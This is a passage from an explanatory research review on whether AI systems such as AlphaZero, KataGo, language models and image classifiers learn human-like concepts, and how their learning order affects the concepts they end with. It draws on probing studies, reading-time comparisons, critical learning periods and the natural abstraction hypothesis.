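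The best probes were about 80–85% accurate for most concepts in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, which is close to chance if half the examples contain the concept. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift toward "alien representations".

They also tested whether the probes would work in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before each game. Memorised openings are useless there, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. The team collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, and tested probes fitted on standard chess. The most accurate kind of probe gave these results:

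| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

A knight outpost is a square where a knight is safe from enemy pawns. The researchers describe the drops as 10–20%, but across their three kinds of probe, only 4 of the 18 comparisons show a drop of at least ten percentage points. All 18 show some drop, so some loss is likely. With so few positions, the size of the drop for any one concept is uncertain.

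The researchers infer that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles. This may be partly right, because the network also plays much worse in Chess960. But some of the lost accuracy could be due to the probes, which may have learned features that correlate with outposts in standard chess but not in Chess960. Accuracy for outposts stayed at 72.5% when new probes were fitted on Chess960 positions. This is weak evidence that the network is at fault, because 40 examples are very few for a probe with 1,024 input activations.

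### Does the network become alien?

The researchers write that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable at chess, but they examined only one finished network. That network uses all 18 layers to choose each move, so its later layers are not a stronger player than its early ones. A concept that is readable at layer 2 but not at layer 15 may still have contributed to the choice. Only checkpoints from earlier in training could show whether the network used to be more human-like.

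The probes also can't distinguish a lost concept from one the network has finished using or stored differently. The most accurate probes read the activations at only one of the 79 places in the input sequence, so they would miss information held elsewhere. Another probe, a small neural network, read all 79 places and could detect more complicated encodings. It also became less accurate in later layers, but its accuracy on standard chess was only 57–67%, well below that of the simpler probes. Because it does poorly even where the information is known to be present, its failures elsewhere are weak evidence that a concept is missing.

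The high accuracy in early layers may be misleading too. The network's input includes both the position and a candidate move, which in this study was the move the network chose. If that move pushes the g-pawn, a probe could detect "advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn" from the move itself, even if the layer encodes little about strategy. Unlike the AlphaZero study, this study didn't test probes on the raw input, which would show how much such shortcuts contribute to the accuracy.

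Finally, Ju and colleagues note that the network learned chess from games annotated by Stockfish 16. Any drift from human concepts might therefore come from imitating an engine. Because the network did not teach itself, the result can't show what self-play does to an agent's concepts.

### Following a concept through training

To find out whether human concepts fade as an agent improves, a study would need to follow the same concepts through many checkpoints of a self-taught agent. At each one, it would measure how readable a concept is in every layer, using enough examples to fit more flexible probes and comparing the results with the raw input. It would also have to alter the activations that carry the concept and see whether the agent's moves or evaluations change. The combinations would mean different things:

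| Readability in late layers as training continues | Effect of altering the concept's activations where they are readable | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays large | The network still uses the concept, but earlier in its computation |
| Falls | Shrinks | The network relies on the concept less |
| Stays high | Shrinks | The network still carries the information but relies on it less |

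Such changes are hard to make without side effects. McGrath and colleagues warn that altering activations can push a network into states that never occur in play, where its output stops making sense. Changing the position instead often changes several concepts at once. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. The paired positions in Go avoid much of this problem because breaking a loop leaves nearly everything else the same.

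KataGo's developers have published its whole training history, so researchers could test every checkpoint on these pairs. If early versions judged loops correctly and later ones did not, the concept would have weakened during training. If no version before December 2022 judged them correctly, the concept would have been missing all along.

Game results alone could wrongly suggest that KataGo once understood loops and then forgot them, because the adversary that beat the later KataGo did much worse against a very early checkpoint. The team's Go expert saw a different reason in games from an earlier stage of the attack, when it already aimed at large groups. The early checkpoint made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

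## Do vision and language networks stay human-like as they improve?

Whether networks stay human-like as they improve depends on the measure. During training, the word predictions of English language models first become more like those of human readers, then less. Image classifiers follow a similar pattern as they become more accurate. On other measures, networks keep becoming more human-like with scale.

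Studying vision and language networks helps with two weaknesses of the evidence from game agents. Researchers can compare these networks directly with human behaviour, such as reading speed or mistakes, without first choosing a list of concepts to probe for. They can also repeat the comparison at dozens of checkpoints, or across a hundred networks of different ability. But the networks learn from text and labels that people produced, so some of their likeness to humans comes from the data.

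### Grammar stages in children and language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023, *Language acquisition*) trained 48 copies of a small language model, GPT-2, on Wikipedia text to compare its progress with children's. The copies differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training text. Every 100 updates, the researchers gave each copy 96 tests made up of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. A copy passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

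All the copies ended up better than chance on 64 of the tests, and they learned these in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74 between copies. But the learning of different skills overlapped, and scores on nearly all of the tests that took longest to learn began to improve within the first 300 updates.

The data on children came from recordings of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 months to almost six years. Children first produce simple sentences, then questions with words such as "what", and then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw sang". Only three of the 96 tests matched these stages, and 46 of the 48 copies learned them in the children's order.

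This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three skills can come in only six orders, and a learner that picked them up in random order would match the children one time in six. The 48 copies also share a design and a training text, so they show that this learner's order is stable, but they don't count as 48 independent matches.

The order also depends on when a skill counts as learned. For the comparison with children, Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned once accuracy passed 55%. When they instead counted it as learned once a copy reached 90% of its own final accuracy, verb agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills learned, and one difficult type of question was among the first. They suspect that noise distorts this second measure on tests where the copies never did well.

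A copy could also pass a test without having learned the rule. In "The cat of the ladies is hungry", the verb must agree with "cat", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would produce "are". At the relative-clause stage, the copies never scored above chance on sentences like this. They still passed the stage because matching the nearest noun often gives the right answer. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text got over 75% of these hard cases right, so in this respect scale made the model more human-like.

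The evidence for a shared learning order is weaker for vocabulary. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) tested several measures of when a model learns a word, and none correlated strongly with the age at which children learn it. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) predicted the age at which children learn each word from its frequency, concreteness and word class. Adding the models' learning order did not improve the prediction. Models and children may both learn common words early simply because they encounter them more often. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that frequency could also explain their grammar result, since simple sentences are more common than nested ones.

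The training text also matters. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), models learned verb meanings before syntax on every kind of text, but the gap was largest when they trained on speech addressed to children.

### Two billion tokens

Reading speed allows a finer comparison, because people slow down at words they did not expect. The corresponding quantity for a model is a word's surprisal:

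surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

If a model gives "tea" a probability of 1/4 and "paint" a probability of 1/1,024 after "She drank a cup of", the surprisal is 2 bits for "tea" and 10 bits for "paint".

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, studied eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. For each checkpoint, the researchers measured how much adding its surprisal to basic facts such as word length improved predictions of these times.

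For most of the models, surprisal was most useful after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training, and then became less so. Model size made no systematic difference at that peak, but by the end of training, the larger a model was, the worse it matched human readers.

A model's early similarity to human readers was therefore a poor guide to its final similarity. The eight models were about equally close to human readers after two billion tokens of training, but some then drifted further away than others.

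Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, trace the decline to rare words. They divided the words in four English reading datasets into five groups by frequency, and larger models were at the greatest disadvantage in the rarest group. Models learn to predict common words first. As they learn rarer ones, their match with readers improves, then declines once they predict those words better than people can.

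Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example of a sentence saying that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. Many readers can't predict the city's name, but a large model has memorised it. Oh and Linzen estimate that a child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, so even the two-billion-token peak comes after about twenty times that amount. They also blame the models' short-term memory, since a model can retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier that a reader may have forgotten.

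### Does the reading-time peak hold up?

The rise and fall holds up in English. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, replicated it with another set of readers and extended the analysis to two more model families. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found the same disadvantage in larger models whose training data excluded the test passages, which addresses the concern that larger models might have seen those passages during training.

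Michaelov and Levy explain the peak differently. Early in training, a model's predictions depend mostly on which words tend to follow the previous one or two. Reading times may reflect the same statistics, because readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word and must plan the next eye movement before they have fully processed the sentence. Across the Pythia checkpoints, how well the model matched the time of readers' first look at a word rose and fell with its resemblance to word-pair statistics (a correlation of 0.99).

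If this is right, the later checkpoints may have moved away from a quick, shallow part of reading rather than from human understanding. Michaelov and Levy cite research in which more powerful models better predict other measures of language processing. But *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models also predict brain scans less well.

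The peak is less general in Chinese. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models on about 30 billion tokens and compared 40 checkpoints of each with three groups of readers. These are the results for the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the total time readers spent on each word:

| Text | Tokens at the best fit | Loss of fit by the end of training |
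|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 13.5 billion | 3% |
| News reports | 2.5 billion | 24% |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 0.17 billion | 85% |

For the novel, larger models also matched readers better. Genre alone probably doesn't explain this, because Oh and colleagues found the opposite in English datasets, one of which was also a detective novel. Zhu and colleagues could not identify the cause.

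The most serious challenge comes from *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025). A model's predictions normally come from its last layer. The researchers applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters, inner layers usually matched human reading times better than the last layer did. When the researchers compared each model's best layer, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones.

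Larger models tend to have more layers, so there are more chances for one of them to score well. But with one of the study's two methods, about 80% of the inner layers in the larger models typically beat the best last-layer result from the same model family, so the finding doesn't depend on a few layers that did well by chance. Larger models still did worse in one task where readers choose between two possible next words, and in several languages other than English. The study also covered only finished models, so it can't show whether the inner layers have their own peak during training.

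AlphaZero shows a similar pattern: some human concepts are easiest to detect in its early layers and harder to detect in later ones. A large language model may still compute something like a reader's quick expectation before it produces a prediction that no reader could make. The drift of final predictions away from human ones is well established for English, but it doesn't show that the network has lost its human-like processing.

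### Image classifiers past their most human-like point

Most of the evidence on vision comes from comparing finished networks of different accuracy rather than checkpoints of one network. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the activity of neurons in the visual system better, but this relationship later weakened.

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the parts of a picture that people and 84 networks rely on. The human data came from a game in which players uncovered the parts of a picture that would help a partner name the object. For the networks, the team calculated how strongly each pixel affected the answer.

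The best match, from a network called DenseNet121, reached only 38% of the agreement between people. The match got worse among more accurate networks. The most accurate one correctly classified 85.8% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but its match was 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks matched people no better than a single average map that mostly marks the centre of the picture.

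Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) report a similar trade-off in monkeys in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. They used 135 networks to predict the responses of 95 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. More accurate networks tended to predict the responses less well. However, each of the two monkeys saw only 14 pictures, and one of the paper's examples shows no decline, since a network with 84.9% accuracy predicted the responses as well as one with 74.3%.

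Linsley and colleagues also found the decline in three other sets of recordings, but according to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), earlier comparisons showed networks' similarity to brains levelling off at high accuracy. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different networks can get similar brain scores, so the scores may be too coarse to distinguish a plateau from a slight fall.

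A network can become more accurate without becoming less human-like. Fel and colleagues penalized networks during training whenever they relied on different parts of a picture from those people had chosen. This raised one network's match with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and also made it more accurate. The training aimed for a better match, but networks trained this way also improved in two ways it had not targeted. They predicted the monkeys' neurons better, and they became more human-like in a separate test of judging whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal.

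Recent models show both outcomes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 of them on visual grouping, which is how people see separate elements as belonging together. The study measured whether models and people made mistakes on the same trials, using a score that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if a model and a person are each right 80% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of trials by chance. If they actually do so on 84%, κ is 0.5.

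Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 had a lower κ with people than people have with each other. The other four, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached or exceeded the human level by the study's best estimate. The older finding still describes most accurate models, but the best recent ones combine high accuracy with human-like mistakes. Training data may be part of the reason. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity* cites evidence that training on larger and more varied sets of pictures makes a network's behaviour more human-like.

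### When likeness rises and when it falls

Networks are most likely to become less human-like as they improve when they can outdo people at what the researchers compare. A reader is surprised by "Tupelo" because they don't know a fact, so a model that learns the fact must become less like the reader. Where people are already close to perfect, a network becomes more human-like as it improves. Adults get about 96% right on one of the grammar benchmarks that Evanson and colleagues used, so a model that masters verb agreement becomes more like them.

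This account fits vision less well. Fel and colleagues suggest that some of the extra accuracy comes from shortcuts, such as backgrounds that happen to go with certain labels. A network that relies on shortcuts can become less human-like without understanding pictures better than people do.

None of these studies tested an agent trained by self-play, so any conclusion about game agents is an inference. By the same reasoning, a superhuman agent's moves should eventually diverge from people's, but its handling of rules that people already apply correctly could keep getting closer to theirs. KataGo's trouble with loops shows that this convergence is not guaranteed.

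Training on human data should also keep language and vision networks closer to people than an agent that has never seen a human game. If these networks still drift away from human-like behaviour, self-play agents have even less to keep them human-like. But language models drift partly because they memorise far more human writing than anyone could read, and AlphaZero has no comparable store of facts. Reading times also reflect a fraction of a second of processing rather than the concepts a reader ends up with.

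It is therefore plausible that game agents become more human-like and then less so as they improve, but we can't predict from the language and vision results when the peak would come or which concepts would drift away from human ones. A more direct test would compare the moves and mistakes of many checkpoints from one self-play run with those of human players in the same positions.

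## Does the learning order shape the final concepts, or does the task shape both?

The learning order and the final concepts probably both depend mostly on the task. The way a game or a set of pictures is built makes some concepts easier to learn than others, and it also largely determines which concepts are still useful at the end of training. Early training can have lasting effects too, mainly where the task allows several good answers or where a network can no longer revise what it learned first. A human-like learning order is therefore only weak evidence of human-like final concepts.

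### Three explanations of a shared order

AlphaZero used material before king safety, as human beginners do, and it still used both late in training. One explanation is that what it learned early shaped what it learned later. An agent that starts with material might build its other ideas around material, and would have ended up with different ideas if it had started with king safety.

Alternatively, the structure of chess could determine both the learning order and the final concepts. Losing a queen for nothing decides most games, so any learner would soon find out that queens matter and would have no reason to unlearn it. King safety depends on more details of the position and would take longer to learn. The order would then have no influence on the final concepts.

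Some concepts may also be prerequisites for others. A chess player can hardly judge a sacrifice without some idea of what the pieces are worth. McGrath and colleagues call piece value a "keystone concept" and think it reasonable that the network should learn about material before it learns the advantage of mobile pieces. But two learners can share a prerequisite and still form different concepts from it.

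All three explanations fit AlphaZero's timeline, and more than one could be true. They differ in what should happen if researchers change the early part of training:

| Explanation | Expected effect of changing what an agent learns first |
|---|---|
| Early steps cause later ones | The agent ends up with different concepts, even after long further training |
| The task fixes order and outcome | The agent may take longer, but ends up with the same concepts |
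| Some concepts are prerequisites | Later concepts don't develop until the agent has learned the missing one |

Prerequisites can't explain the whole human order. AlphaGo Zero learned much of Go before it learned ladders, and the Hex agent learned simple and complex connections in parallel. At least part of the human order must therefore reflect what people find easy or what teachers choose to teach first.

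### Why strong patterns come first

The idea that the task fixes both the learning order and the final concepts has the clearest mathematical support. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied deep linear networks, in which each layer only takes weighted sums of the layer below. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns in a more complicated way, and they worked out the whole course of that learning exactly.

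The network receives an item and has to predict its properties. In a small example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, and each item has a property of its own, such as flying or having petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits these associations into separate patterns. One pattern distinguishes animals from plants, another the bird from the fish, and another the flower from the tree. Each pattern has a strength *s*, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data. The animal–plant pattern is stronger than the bird–fish one.

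If the network starts with small random weights, its knowledge of a pattern at time *t* is

*a*(*t*) = *s* *e*^(2*st*/τ) / (*e*^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

Here *a*₀ is the small starting value and τ is a time constant, which is shorter when the network makes larger updates. Over time, *a* rises from *a*₀ to *s*. With τ = 1 and *a*₀ = 0.001, the network reaches half of a pattern's strength at

*t* = ln(*s*/0.001 − 1) / (2*s*)

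For three patterns with invented strengths, the formulas give:

| Strength *s* | Time to half-strength | Share learned at *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.5% |

The differences are large because learning speeds up as the network's weights grow. The network has two sets of weights, and the effect of changing one set depends on the size of the other. While both are near zero, changing either has almost no effect. As they grow, each makes changes to the other more effective, and this happens faster for stronger patterns. The result is a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also describes this pattern.

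If two learners have the same data, but one stops at *t* = 2 and the other continues to *t* = 10, both learn the patterns in the same order and are indistinguishable up to *t* = 2. But the learner that continues ends up with about 98% of the weakest pattern, while the other has almost none of it. Two learners can therefore share a learning order but end up with different knowledge because one kept learning for longer. This example is only an illustration, not a model of people, who learn from teachers and books and don't all stop at the same place.

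In this model, learning the early patterns doesn't affect how the network learns the later ones. The formula for each pattern contains only that pattern's own strength and starting value, so removing the strongest pattern from the data would not change when or how well the network learned the weakest.

A network with a single layer of weights learns each pattern to half-strength at about *t* = 0.69, however strong the pattern is. It therefore has essentially no learning order, yet it ends up with the same knowledge as the deep network. The data alone determine what both networks finally know, while the order also depends on having more than one layer.

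Even human-like mistakes made during training can be undetectable in a network's final predictions. Partway through training, the deep network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls, because the network learns that salmon and canaries are both animals before it learns to separate birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones. The single-layer network never makes such mistakes, but at the end of training nobody could tell from the predictions which network had made them.

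The model's training data are fixed, however, which leaves out an important feature of self-play. AlphaZero generates its own data, so when it learns what pieces are worth, its games change, and so do the patterns it can learn from them. King safety may hardly affect results while both sides are giving away queens. In that case, learning about material would strengthen the link between king safety and results. Self-play would then make material a prerequisite for learning about king safety, even though the rules don't require that order.

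### Four AlphaZero runs and one opening

Self-play also allows small early differences to grow. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting parameters and compared how the networks answered the Ruy Lopez, which begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's two main replies are 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, and the more traditional 3...a6. After a million updates, the networks gave these probabilities:

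| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run B | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run C | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run D | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Each run strongly preferred one of the two main replies, although many experts today consider them equally good. The preference formed early and lasted, and one run adopted the Berlin after about 100,000 updates. The search favours moves that the network already rates as probable, and the network then imitates the search, so a slight early lead for one move could grow until the other had a probability near zero.

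The concepts were much more stable than the openings. McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes on a second run, and the results matched those from the first. They call these runs seeds 1 and 3, but don't say whether the numbers follow the order of the rows above. If they do, these are runs A and C, which chose different replies.

The split suggests that chance early in training can settle a choice between equally good moves without changing the main concepts. This fits the view that the task determines the concepts. But the split doesn't test whether learning order matters, because the two runs also learned their concepts in much the same order.

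The probes might also have missed differences in more specialised knowledge. The Berlin often leads to an early endgame that experts have studied in depth. A network that plays the Berlin in most of its Ruy Lopez games trains on many more of these endgames than one that almost never plays it, so it could develop ideas about them that the other network lacks. Probes for general concepts such as mobility, fitted on a broad sample of human games, would probably not reveal that difference.

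### Starting from human games in Go

Two Go programs differed more in their early training. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol learned from expert human games before it improved through self-play, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play. If early training strongly influenced later learning, the Lee Sedol version should have stayed much closer to human practice.

AlphaGo first learned from human games and AlphaGo Zero started from random play, but both ended up with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar moves. AlphaGo did not stay very close to human play, and it found moves as unconventional as the fifth-line shoulder hit. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some of the standard human corner sequences.

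For a more direct comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict expert moves from human games. It remained better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. This shows that a network stays closer to human play while it is imitating people. The imitating network didn't go on to self-play, so the comparison can't show how long the influence of a human start would have lasted.

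The trouble with loops in Go also seems to depend little on where training starts, since it affects both KataGo and the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained only on human games. The second network's trouble suggests that learning from people at the start is not enough to give a program the human concept of a living group.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the starting point, because AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero also differed in network design and the information they received about the board. A fair test would train one of two copies of a program on human games first, then give both the same amount of self-play. Researchers could then search each network for concepts that the other lacks. Comparing the programs' playing strength would not be enough, since two equally strong programs can rely on different concepts.

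### Giving a network an infant's eyesight

The best evidence that early steps can cause later ones comes from vision. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures that changed as human eyesight does from birth to age 25. Early in training, the pictures were blurred and nearly colourless, and lacked the faint detail that infants can't see. They gradually became normal.

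The researchers then tested whether the networks recognised objects by shape or by texture, using pictures in which the two conflict, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. Adults identify the object by shape in about 96% of such pictures, and four-year-olds in about 90%. A network trained on normal pictures throughout did so in only 34%.

With infant-like training, the figure rose to between 70% and 90%, depending on settings such as how fast the network develops. Each pass through the training pictures covered four months of development in the version that reached 70%, and one month in the version that reached 90%. The 70% version was slightly more accurate than the standard network on ordinary pictures (65.0% against 63.0%). An intermediate version reached 83% but lost about four percentage points of accuracy.

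Training on degraded pictures at any time might have the same effect, so the researchers tested whether order matters by training another network on the same stages of eyesight in random order. This network relied on shape less than the one trained in the human order, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Recent experience can't easily explain the difference, because the human-order network stopped receiving the worst pictures long before training ended, while the shuffled network kept receiving them.

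Here, a human-like order did lead to a more human-like result. It also improved results on a different test, of finding abstract shapes hidden in scenes. The most shape-based version recognised 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% for a standard network.

But this order differs from AlphaZero's because the researchers controlled what the network could see. The early pictures contained little of the fine texture on which it would otherwise have relied. Most of the effect came from limiting contrast, which alone raised the reliance on shape to 73%, while blur alone raised it only to 41%. Nobody withheld information from AlphaZero. It learned material first with the whole board in view, so it wasn't kept to human-like concepts by a lack of alternatives. The vision experiment shows that an order people impose can have lasting effects, but an order that arises by itself may not.

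### How permanent are early effects?

Early blur can also do lasting harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, inspired by animals and children who never fully recover their sight after an early eye defect. They blurred pictures of 32 × 32 pixels by shrinking them to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a network on the blurred pictures for a while, then on clear ones for another 160 passes through the data.

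If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up with one that had seen only clear pictures, and it made up to three times as many errors. A 40-pass period of blur did the most harm during the early phase of rapid learning, and little or no harm later.

Not every early change had this effect. Networks that started with upside-down pictures or swapped category labels soon recovered. Starting with random noise instead of pictures did less damage than starting with blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that pictures have no fine structure, while one trained on noise learns nothing about pictures.

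They also measured how strongly the network's answers depended on the connections in each layer. After training on blurred pictures, the answers depended mostly on the top layer. The middle layers regained their importance if clear pictures were introduced soon enough, but the balance between layers hardly changed if they were introduced late. So the early pictures affected which layers the network relied on as well as how often it was right.

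Later work suggests that much of the damage can be undone. Researchers often reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, as training proceeds. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a rate that fell by 3% after every pass. After 100 passes, the rate is about a twentieth of its original value, so a network that switches to clear pictures at that point can change only slowly. When Pawlak reset the rate to its starting value, the gap in accuracy almost closed.

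The falling learning rate can't be the only cause, because Achille and colleagues found a similar effect with a constant one. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of recovery, since a network that regains its score may still keep some effects of its early training. In another of Pawlak's experiments, only some categories had degraded pictures at first. The network later confused those categories with others, even when its overall accuracy was high.

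Deep linear networks help show which effects can last. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) gave a network two separate pathways, comparable to two eyes, whose outputs add up. When they blocked one pathway early in training, the other learned all the patterns and kept them after the block ended. When they blocked it late, the two pathways shared the patterns about equally.

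In both cases, however, the two pathways' contributions added up to the same total. If a pattern in the data has a strength of 10, the pathways might contribute 5 each or 10 and 0, but training always brings the sum to 10. The early block changed where the network stored what it learned, but not the content. This can still matter to people who want to read concepts off a network, since a probe on the blocked pathway would find nothing.

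Learning order can change the final outcome when the data don't determine a single answer. Kleinman and colleagues also trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a table, as a film service does to predict ratings. Many completed tables can fit the entries the network sees. Training on a different table first could make the network settle on a worse completion if what it had already learned was enough to fit the visible entries.

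The Ruy Lopez split is similar. Neither reply is clearly better, so chance early in training determines which one the network comes to prefer. But ignoring what pieces are worth hurts a player in nearly every game, so all of AlphaZero's runs should learn piece values eventually. We should therefore expect early training to have its clearest lasting effects where the alternatives work about equally well, or in situations too rare for later training to correct a mistake.

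### Rearranging a Mario level

The order of lessons in a game can determine whether an agent learns at all. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) built a simplified version of the video game's first level. The game's designers had introduced obstacles gradually, starting with open ground and a single enemy. Ponnock and Ho cut the level into six segments and arranged them in the original order, in reverse and in ten random orders. They then trained a simple agent that records the average reward following each action in each situation.

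| Order of segments | Wins at the end of training | Attempts needed to win half the time | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7% | 2,771 | 0 of 10 |
| Random (average) | 89.0% | 3,333 | 1 of 50 |
| Reversed | 48.5% | 6,586 | 4 of 10 |

The reversed order did worst, mainly because four of its ten runs almost never won. The other six must have averaged roughly 74–81%. For this agent, most random orders came close to the original, and the best slightly exceeded it at 95.2%.

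The failures may have a similar cause to the damage from early blur. The agent tries random actions less often as training goes on, and only 1% of the time after about 4,600 attempts. If it hasn't got past a difficult first segment by then, it has little chance of learning how. More exploration later in training might have rescued some of the failed runs, just as a higher learning rate rescued Pawlak's networks.

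The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning order, because rearranging the segments also changes the level that the agent has to complete. Training agents on the segments in different orders and then testing them all on the same level would separate the effect of order from that of the final task. Ponnock and Ho also measured wins rather than concepts, and two agents that win equally often could have learned different things about the game.

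### What a human-like order is worth as evidence

If the task makes nearly every learner follow a similar order, then seeing that order tells us little about any one of them. Suppose we think it equally likely that an agent's final concepts are human-like (*F*) or not. Suppose also that a human-like order (*O*) has a probability of 0.9 when the final concepts are human-like and 0.8 when they are not. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule,

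P(*F* | *O*) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

Seeing a human-like learning order raises the probability that an agent has human-like concepts only from 50% to 53%. The rise is small because the order is almost as common among agents that end up with different concepts as among those with human-like ones, where its probability is 0.9. If only 30% of the agents with different concepts showed the order, the probability would rise to 75%.

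It would be more informative to observe that an agent did not learn in a human-like order. This would lower the probability that its final concepts are human-like from 50% to 33%, because a non-human-like order is twice as likely when the final concepts are not human-like (0.2 against 0.1). The weak claim is therefore true in this example, since the probability is higher after a human-like order (53%) than after a non-human-like one (33%), but a human-like order still gives us almost no reason for confidence that the concepts are human-like.

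The real figures are unknown, and the 0.8 is the harder one to estimate. Estimating it requires records of how a set of agents learned, all of whose final concepts turned out not to be human-like. Language models offer a rough parallel, since models that matched human readers about equally well early in training later diverged from them by different amounts. For game agents, researchers have examined only a few training histories closely, and several of those come from repeated runs of the same program.

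## Do natural abstractions explain the shared concepts and allow for new ones?

Natural abstractions plausibly explain why self-taught agents and people share concepts, and they allow for concepts that people haven't found yet. But the mathematical theory doesn't yet identify particular concepts such as king safety, and it doesn't predict when an agent should learn them. Go programs' trouble with loops also counts against the strongest version of the idea.

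If a game's structure largely determines which concepts stay useful, we would like a theory of which ones do. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed such a theory for the world in general, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### What the hypothesis claims

Part of the hypothesis is that the world allows short summaries. A person can predict how a gear will affect the rest of a machine from its speed of rotation, without tracking its atoms. Few people would dispute this. A bolder claim is that learners with different designs and goals find the same summaries, and a further claim is that these include people's own concepts. Learners could find the same summaries without sharing people's concepts. For example, chess programs might all converge on summaries that people never use.

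Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to form a discrete set. For example, he expects learners to settle on a gear's speed and its temperature as separate quantities, rather than on any of the endlessly many mixtures of the two, such as the speed multiplied by the square root of the temperature.

His standard example is a gas in a closed container. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but we can predict most of what the gas will do to things around it from its temperature alone. A thermometer gives almost the same reading in any part of the container. Once we know the temperature, learning the exact motions of the molecules in one corner barely helps us predict those in another, because collisions quickly scramble the details.

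### Two conditions on a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn these two features of temperature into a definition. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the unknown bias of a coin. Suppose a system has two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ) (mediation)

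*H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε (redundancy)

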